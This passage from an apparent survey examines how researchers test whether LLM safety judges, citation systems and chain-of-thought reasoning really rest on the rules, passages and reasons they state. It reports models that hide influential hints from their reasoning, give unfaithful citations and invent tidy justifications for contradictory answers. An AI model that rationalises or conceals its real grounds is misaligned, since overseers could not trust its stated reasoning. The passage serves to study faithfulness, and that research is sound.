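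Before building LPG, Li and colleagues ran their own removal test on other models, deleting only the rules that each unsafe conversation broke. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model made for custom policies, did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. In both papers, reasoning made verdicts depend more on the rules, and training a model specifically to check policies did not guarantee this dependence.

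These models work from a list of policies, whereas legal work usually starts from a named authority, such as an article of a treaty. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required seven open-weight models to name the authority they relied on, then changed which authority the question was about. For instance, a model might judge the same facts once under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and once under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

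On the European cases, changing the article altered 31–59% of verdicts, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing the article altered 14–23% for the five models given both tests. The models usually named the article they were asked about, but the prompt told them to name their authority, so this shows little more than that they followed instructions. Many of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither.

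A smaller set of contract cases avoids this problem. Each model had 12 cases in which the two clauses required opposite answers, so a perfect model would always change its verdict. The models did so in 50–67% of them. Neglect of the clause could explain this, but so could ordinary mistakes. If a model is right with probability a on each clause and its errors are independent, its verdict changes when it is right both times or wrong both times, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². The models' accuracy on contracts was 58–77%, which gives 51–64%, so the results are about what one would expect from models that consult the clause but often misread it.

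The clearest positive result comes from *TenetBench*. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers in which their LLM judge had found a breach of a professional code, and replaced the clause it was judging against. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" in 91.3% of cases when the new clause came from another profession's code, and in 68.7% when it came from the same code.

The lower figure, 68.7%, is close to what we would expect from a judge that reads the clause, so it doesn't mean the judge was careless. In a blind reading of 30 substituted clauses of each kind, none from another profession applied to the answer, but nine from the same code did. Substituting a clause from the same code should therefore change only about 70% of the violation verdicts. The judge gave identical verdicts on all 300 answers in three repeat runs with the original clauses, so chance variation doesn't explain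 the changes.

Even so, this test is easier than the one LPG failed. A judge can reject a clause about notaries in a case about a psychologist just by noticing that it covers the wrong subject. To learn whether the judge follows a clause's content, a tester would have to replace the clause with one on the same subject that permits the conduct.

### Tests on newer models

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a rule-change test on more recent models. Each model reads a record of an AI agent's actions and judges whether the agent behaved safely under a written policy. The researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations".

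They also measured two controls: how often the verdict changed when they reran an identical prompt, and how often it changed when they reworded the policy without altering its meaning. Three annotators had to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. The last column of the table gives the second rate minus the first.

| Judge | Changed by the lenient policy | Changed by a rerun | Extra changes from rewording |
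|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should under a more lenient rule. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so these judges are clearly responding to the policy. The verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, changed no more after rewording than after a rerun.

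The controls matter when the effect of a rule change is small. If 7% of verdicts change after a rule is deleted and 6% change on a rerun, there is little evidence that the deletion had any effect. *Verdict Without the Rule* reports no rerun rate, so some of its changed verdicts may be noise. Rewording can also change more verdicts than one would expect. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions from their original clauses to a section at the front, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the rerun rate.

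A judge can change more verdicts than the new rule warrants. Weng and colleagues drew their cases from a sample in which half were ambiguous, meaning that human annotators gave one label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. If the 200 cases in this test kept that balance, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, so it may have allowed conduct that the lenient policy still forbids. Only about 10% of cases in the original dataset are ambiguous, so all five judges would probably change fewer verdicts on more typical cases.

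Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and defined steerability as the share of verdicts that change when the safety policy changes. They found that the judges mostly applied the idea of safety they had learned in training, even when the prompt gave a different one.

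The two papers changed their policies in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Weng and colleagues relaxed the threshold for familiar kinds of harm. Alloula and colleagues also tried policies that conflict with what models usually learn, such as counting sexual content as safe or neutral information about violence as unsafe. A judge could adjust its strictness well but still fail to apply an unfamiliar rule. A platform with an unusual rule, such as one that lets tenants publish their landlord's home address, should test its model on that rule rather than rely on a general score.

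Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to count only cases where the new policy conflicts with a model's habits, which would answer the objection about easy cases. They first asked two small open-weight models to decide, without a policy, whether to remove or allow posts. They then gave each model a lenient policy for the posts it had removed and a strict policy for the posts it had allowed. The new policy changed between 10% and 80% of these verdicts.

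The low end of that range probably exaggerates the models' resistance. Barreto and colleagues treated every post that a model had allowed as a conflict with the strict policy, but some of those posts are acceptable under both policies. The 10% figure, for example, is for Llama-3.1-8B under a policy that permits only medical claims with mainstream support. If the model had allowed an accurate claim about vaccines, it was right to keep allowing it under that policy. A sound version of this test would establish the correct verdict for each post under the new policy and count only the posts where that verdict differs from the model's original one.

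### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare final verdicts, so they miss any effect too small to change "compliant" to "non-compliant". Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for smaller effects in its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from these activations, such as whether the case is a violation.

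The probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* uses the direction from the average activations for labelled violations to the average for labelled compliant cases. It scores a new case by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text, and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from the wrong area. It fell to 0.563 with the rule but no case. The probe was measuring whether the case description sounds like a violation, much as the word-frequency classifier does.

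*Verdict Without the Rule* uses the same kind of probe to investigate why verdicts stay the same when the rule changes. A model might register the change internally but give the same answer anyway, in which case the probe's score should move a lot, or the change might barely affect its assessment. Deleting, swapping or negating the rule moved the score by only 13–23% of its average size, which favours the second explanation.

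This can't show that the model failed to represent the rule, because the probe measures one direction, in one layer, at the last token of the text, and the rule could affect the activations elsewhere. Another probe distinguished rules on the same topic as the case from other rules with an AUROC of 0.90, but its direction was unrelated to the verdict. The main probe is also sensitive to layout, and its AUROC dropped to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case.

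Sadhu and colleagues also tried to influence verdicts by pushing the activations along the probe's direction. No setting significantly improved accuracy in either of the two models they tested, and some settings seemed to reduce it. This is evidence against this simple fix, but it doesn't show which parts of the model determine the verdict.

Another approach keeps the rule fixed and hides parts of the facts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, describe a case in which Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing slight injuries, while Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. They masked different combinations of phrases and measured how much each combination contributed to a model's verdict that Andy had committed assault. Legal experts and volunteers had marked which phrases should matter. "With an axe" and "bit" should count towards the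 verdict on Andy, but "with a shovel" and "death" should not, because they describe what Bob did.

The verdict of assault was correct, but the phrases about Bob contributed to it. Chen and colleagues judged that more than half of the combinations that influenced a verdict, across the models and cases they examined, were unreasonable grounds for it. Combinations differ in strength and many cancel each other out, so this doesn't mean that more than half of each verdict rested on bad grounds. Another limitation is that text with masked phrases is unlike anything a model normally reads. But the method can find a fault that changing the rule would miss, because a model can respond correctly to every change in the law on assault and still apply that law to the wrong person's actions.

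## Whether the model used the passage it cites

A model could return "violates" for the neighbour's post based on its general knowledge of platform rules, then look for a clause that fits and cite clause 4.1. The citation would pass every check on the rationale, even though the clause did not affect the verdict.

### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the statement. The support scores described earlier measure only correctness.

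Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the passage. If the model had already learned the answer in training and cited the passage only because it matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is the same.

Under this definition, an incorrect citation counts as unfaithful even if the model used the passage. This would be the case if a model misread clause 4.1 and based its verdict on the misreading.

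### The planting test

A faithful citation should not change when someone adds irrelevant text to the input. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement. The passage it did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers the same question again.
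4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In an example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

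The original experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the words were added to a passage it had judged relevant but left uncited, 55% when they were added to one it had cited for something else, and 12% when they were added to a random passage.

Wallat and colleagues' summary of this result, that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, is easy to misread. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in the most effective variant, excluding repeat answers in which the original phrase didn't reappear. Their sample answers also attach up to three citations to a single phrase, so the model could have cited the altered passage as well as the original.

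### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Some altered passages might have received a citation without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without planting:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In the main variant, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The second term is then known to be zero without a new experiment. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and because the model always chooses the most likely next token, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

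| Question set | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The subtraction matters much more in the variant that uses passages the model had already cited for another sentence. If the tester counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rate without planting is 100%, because the tester selected only passages that the model had cited. The raw rate of 79–90% would suggest widespread unfaithfulness on its own, but the attributable rate is negative, from −10 to −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 11–20%.

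The missing control does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%, since the control is zero in the matching variant. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model. The training mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. The only statistically significant difference in attributable rate between an agent and the original model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse.

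The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which is half the original rate on NQ and HAGRID, so it could have missed a smaller improvement there. The RAGTruth estimates are more precise and are consistent with an improvement of at most 0.7 points. All the models received the same five passages, but the agents normally run their own searches, so they might cite differently in ordinary use.

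### What a moved citation proves

When a citation moves to the planted words, it shows that the model chooses citations at least partly by matching surface wording. The model may still have used the original passage. It may have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker, written the answer, and only then looked for a passage with similar words. In that case the answer came from the article both times, and only the second citation is wrong.

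A model told to answer only from the passages might also reasonably treat the planted words as evidence, since they are in the cartoon summary, just after a mention of the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not check by hand how often it applies.

A citation that doesn't change also doesn't prove that the model used the passage. A model could answer from memory and then carefully compare each passage with its answer. It would cite the Ledger article every time and ignore the planted words, so it would pass the test even though all its citations were post-rationalized.

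Experiments on a model's internal activations suggest that answering and citing can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with one document, either relevant or irrelevant. They swapped activations between the two runs to find the components that affect whether the model adds a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the components that favour citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed how often the answer was right. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

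Models that don't always choose the most likely token can also change their citations by chance. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered questions from fixed search results, and rerunning identical prompts changed whether it cited a given page in 15% of cases. A planting test on such a model therefore needs a rerun with nothing planted.

Layout also affected citations. Rewriting a page's continuous prose as headings and lists, while keeping its facts, increased its citations by an average of 0.5 per answer. A competing page that supported the same fact lost almost no citations.

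### Contradicting the passage

Planting tests how the model chooses its citation. To test where the answer came from, a tester can change the relevant fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with 800 questions for each of six small open-weight models. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that repeats the false number is relying on the passages, while one that keeps the original is relying on memory.

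For example, one model answered 1967 when the passages gave that year for the first iPhone. But when the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it still answered 1977 and cited three of them.

Models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could classify. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

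These rates depend on how the tester edits the passages. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. That model also kept the original number more often when the change was larger, in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that sensibly rejects an absurd date may still use a passage with a believable one.

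The opposite result is also ambiguous. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages, yet it followed the false passage in 191 of those cases. It evidently reads the passages, but when passage and memory agree, either alone could have produced the answer, so this is another case of overdetermination.

Newer models also follow false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five usually answered correctly. After reading a document that argued for a wrong option, the models chose that option in most cases. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation shown to the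 user.

A user who sees only the original passages can't use a support check to detect that the model answered from memory, because the passage and the answer agree. Abbas and colleagues tried to confirm this with an entailment model, which did no better than chance. But they gave it the edited passages, which contradicted every answer from memory, so a competent checker should have detected those answers. The result is therefore better evidence of a weakness in that entailment model than of a limit on support checks in general.

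### Removing the passage

Deleting the cited evidence, like deleting rules in the previous section, is simpler than inventing a false version. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to fact-checking. A model judges whether a set of sentences supports or refutes a claim and cites the sentences it used. The tester deletes those sentences and asks again, for several rounds. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information".

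If a₀ is the share of correct verdicts before any deletion and a₁ is the share that still give the original correct label after the first deletion, then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

If a₀ is 80% and a₁ is 60%, sensitivity is 0.25. A model that switched its verdict every time would score 1. Deng and colleagues found that models often kept their verdict and cited an unrelated sentence or none at all. They conclude that the models rely more on remembered knowledge than on the evidence.

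Some of those verdicts may still have been justified, because the remaining sentences can contain the same information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much this repetition matters in long documents. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in both forms on page 34, so hiding the first chart leaves three copies.

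The researchers tested four models on questions like this. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the location listed in the answer key, but became wrong when they hid every known copy. A tester who hid only that location would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model.

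Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. If a platform's help page repeats clause 4.1, for example, no combination of deletions can prove that the model used the clause rather than the help page.

### Estimating each passage's influence

Context attribution methods give each passage a score instead of a yes or no. The simplest, leave-one-out, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes when one passage is missing:

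influence of passage j = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except j)

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with clause 4.1 and 0.2 without it, the clause's influence is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If the probability is still 0.8 without the clause because the model can answer from memory, the influence is zero. ContextCite deletes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear formula that estimates each passage's contribution. Both methods need the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which aren't available for many commercial models.

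Abbas and colleagues tested whether such scores could identify the answers they had traced to memory with their contradiction test. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed number | The model's uncertainty about that number with and without the passages | 0.70–0.88 |
| Contrast over the sentence | The probability of the whole sentence with and without the passages | 0.62–0.75 |
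| Leave-one-out | The probability of the answer with and without one passage | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite | The probability of the answer under 64 random deletions | 0.51 |

The ContextCite figure is for one model, and the other rows cover all six. The tester gives the best method the number to examine, an advantage it would lack in practice. When it had to search the answer for a suspicious number, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

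Even the best method is a poor basis for warning users. If failing to flag an answer given from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, warnings are worthwhile only when the share of correct warnings exceeds 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the warnings must be correct, but Abbas and colleagues never got above 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Warnings then reduce the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by no more than 7% for the others.

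Influence scores also change when a model learns the content of a passage. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open-weight models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three that the models had never seen. After training, three of the four attribution methods tended to give lower scores, and the ranking of the passages also changed. An auditor could therefore dismiss a clause as irrelevant when its score is low only because the model knows it well.

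None of the four methods could distinguish the familiar passages from the new ones. The best got 52% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the labels record whether a passage was in the training documents, not whether the model used it when answering. A model can still read a familiar passage and rely on it, so even a perfect measure of use might have scored badly on this test.

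## Telling the reasoning behind a verdict from a later justification

A rationale is not faithful if it leaves out whatever decided the verdict, even when the model did use the passages it cites. Many tests of faithfulness measure something slightly different from this, and a few difficult cases show the differences.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose for now that the platform has dropped clause 7.3, so only clause 4.1 forbids the neighbour's post. A model writes a careful paragraph about home addresses and consent, then returns "violates". It would have returned "violates" whatever the paragraph said, because the post contains the words "go there". The rationale is unfaithful because the reasons didn't produce the verdict, even though they came before it.

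Another model returns "violates" as its first word and then explains that the neighbour never consented. When a tester adds consent to the facts, the verdict changes to "allowed". The lack of consent produced the verdict, so the explanation is faithful even though the model wrote it after the verdict. It would be a post-hoc justification only if the model had reached its verdict in some other way.

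With clause 7.3 restored, a model might rely on both clauses but cite only clause 4.1. Its rationale would be true but incomplete, and could mislead the user, who might get the neighbour's consent, publish the same post, and have it removed again. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, because it approximates a more complicated process. They therefore suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, instead of rejecting a method over one counterexample.

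A tester also has to distinguish whether the written reasons affected the verdict from whether they accurately describe how the model reached it. A model could weigh consent internally, settle on "violates", and then write down exactly what it had weighed. Deleting that text would not change the verdict, even though the text is accurate.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and then a shorter explanation for the user. Most of the tests below examine the chain of thought. Their results may not apply to the explanation, since Luo and colleagues found that references to a conflict in the evidence appear more often in some models' chains of thought than in their explanations.

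### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known test plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask for a verdict.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different verdict, such as "a senior moderator thinks this post is fine".
3. Keep the cases in which the verdict moved to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

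Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, when they found that models' reasoning often left out the biases that had swayed it. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to models that reason at length before answering, and found that these models rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them.

Later figures are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied within model families, with DeepSeek's older R1 at 74.8%. All 12 models date from before the spring of 2026, so the best current models may behave differently.

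The scores also depend on the method used to judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. The figures above come from a Claude Sonnet judge. A second grading procedure raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 97.6% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%, widening the gap between them from 9 points to 26. Graders could reasonably disagree about a model that writes "the moderator's note says this is fine, but I will judge for myself" and then follows the note, because it mentions the hint but doesn't admit being influenced by it.

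Chance can make a model look worse at reporting hints than it is. Suppose that a hint appears in 1,000 cases and 200 verdicts change to the hinted answer, but 50 of those would have changed on a rerun with no hint. A model that mentions every hint that influenced it, and no others, then scores 150 out of 200, or 75%. As with rule changes, the tester needs to know how often verdicts change when the same case is simply rerun.

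A rationale that omits a hint can still include some of the model's real reasons. The moderator's note might lead the model to search the facts for consent, find an old message from the neighbour that said "everyone knows where I live", and treat it as permission. The message would then be part of the real reason for "allowed", although the rationale never mentions the note. A tester can check this by deleting the message and keeping the note, with clause 4.1 again the only relevant rule. If the verdict returns to "violates", the message mattered. If it stays "allowed", the note was enough by itself, and the discussion of consent may have played no part in the verdict.

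A good score is limited evidence too, because the test covers only the influences the tester planted. A model that mentions every note from a senior moderator might still treat posts in dialect more harshly without mentioning the dialect.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer stays the same from the first sentence onward, the later sentences have no effect on it.

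The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning. The model was plainly using the written reasoning, because it continued from the false figure, got 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67% as the closest.

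The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns are scores for how often the damage changed the answer, where 0 means never.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
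| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but fewer than 10% of the school science questions. A model can also depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, reasoning had barely improved the answers, but damaging the reasoning often changed them.

Two further experiments tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing it with rows of dots, which let the model do the same amount of computation, didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so the model's choice of words didn't encode extra useful information. Both results are for one model from 2023.

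These results support a common reply to the hint tests, that a model can't easily bypass its reasoning when the task requires it. On the crossed compliance benchmark described earlier, for example, Llama-3.1-8B solved complete sets only when it could reason first, so at least some of its written steps must have contributed to the verdicts. On an easy case like the neighbour's post, a strong model could return the right verdict with no reasoning, so the reasoning it writes is weaker evidence of how it got there. More cases become easy as models improve, and Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most of the tasks in the study.

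Treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning can mislead. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial belief about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak. A tester who inspected only the unchanged answers would therefore miss many of the unfaithful explanations. Lanham and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, noting that reasoning can come after a conclusion and still describe it faithfully.

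### Tidy arguments for contradictory answers

Planted hints and damaged reasoning are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, and asked each one both ways round. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and in one of these answers it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern.

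When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model should have answered "yes", but it answered "no" 126 times out of 200. This time one of its arguments was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Either argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something other than geography was producing the "no".

Random slips could produce some contradictions, so the researchers set strict criteria. They collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs, and called a pair unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

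- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini met the criteria on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. Models that reason at length had much lower rates: DeepSeek R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger budget raised its rate slightly. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information when given the short budget, but invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" when given the larger one. These models are more than a year old, and the criteria miss occasional contradictions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models rationalise.

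Most commonly, the model changed its facts, giving one release date for a film in its first answer and a different date in the second, which let it return the same answer both times. The wording of the question may have affected which date the model recalled, and the model may then have actually reasoned from the wrong date rather than chosen a date to fit its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the models changed their facts in a systematic direction, but they acknowledge that they haven't established what causes what.

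The test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, which Jacovi and Goldberg found to be an assumption behind much of the research on faithfulness. They point out that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would need far more cases. A model that always answers consistently could still have the same unstated bias every time.

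A platform could run this test on its own cases without knowing the correct verdicts. It would ask the model whether each post breaks the policy and, in a separate conversation, whether the post complies with it. Han and Kim's judges often gave different verdicts on a rule and its negated form. Comparing the two rationales would show where they differ, for instance if one treats the neighbour's old message as consent and the other doesn't mention it.

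Arcuschin and colleagues found another kind of rationalisation in hard mathematics problems. Some models reached a correct conclusion through a step that didn't justify it, and presented the result as a proof. When the researchers showed the same models that step in a separate conversation, the models classified it as illogical. Rechecking a single step this way takes little effort, and it would work equally well on a step from "the neighbour once wrote this" to "the neighbour consented".

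### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

If a tester can predict the outcome from a model's activations before the model has written anything, the reasoning it then writes may not have affected that outcome. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes, the simple formulas described earlier, before the model had generated any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a planted hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that had read the full chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than the language model, so the activations held information about the hint that the language model could not get from the text.

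Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the lean towards "yes" or "no" was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began. But a probe that predicts the verdict from those activations doesn't show what caused it. Most people could predict "violates" after one look at the neighbour's post, yet a model might still need to work through clause 4.1 to reach that verdict. The probe may only be detecting that the case is easy. To settle the question, a tester could take cases in which the probe predicts "violates" and insert reasoning that leads to "allowed". If the model then returns "allowed", the early signal was only a tendency that the reasoning could override.

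Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to show how unfaithful reasoning develops. For each word the model writes, their method translates the activations in successive layers into words, which gives a running account of the ideas the model is processing. They then train a classifier on features of that account to detect unfaithful reasoning and where it begins. Training a classifier usually requires examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, and people can't supply those labels just by reading, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Labels from hint tests or other experiments don't depend on human judgement, but the faults of those experiments carry over to the classifier.

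### What moves human judges

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them, and researchers have measured this in judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal closely modelled on a real war crimes case. A general had supplied an army that he knew was committing atrocities. The judges had to decide whether aiding and abetting a crime requires help "specifically directed" at that crime, in which case the general had to go free.

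The researchers randomly assigned each judge an earlier decision that either required specific direction or rejected the requirement. They also randomly varied whether the general was a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the rulings, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character. Law professors who read a description of the experiment had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

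Judges could justify upholding the general's conviction whichever precedent they were given. Several who had the precedent in his favour upheld the conviction, explaining that the relevant passage was a side remark and did not bind them. Others, who had the opposite precedent, upheld it and cited the precedent as authority. Setting a precedent aside was legitimate here because Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately chosen weak ones, but a reader couldn't tell from an opinion whether the precedent had made any difference.

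Only 31 judges took part, so the 45-point gap is a rough estimate. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, and the gap between the defendants shrank to nine points. Changing the precedent made a five- or six-point difference, and neither effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, its effect was about twice as large, at 10 or 11 points, but this too could be chance. Citing the precedent was therefore, at best, a weak sign that it had influenced the ruling.

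Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, analysed the 48 Chinese judges who took part in the experiment. Of those with a precedent that strongly favoured the general, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those with the other two precedents. The judges also spent more time reading the precedent than the statute, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite most earlier decisions, so the omissions probably reflect what a Chinese judgment may contain more than any wish to mislead. A model that follows a template for its rationales could omit its real grounds for the same reason.

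Each judge decided one version of the case, so these experiments can't identify which judges wrote unfaithful reasons. They show only that, as a group, the judges responded to something their reasons left out. Testing a model is easier in this respect, because a tester can give it every version of the same case.

### Models in the same experiments

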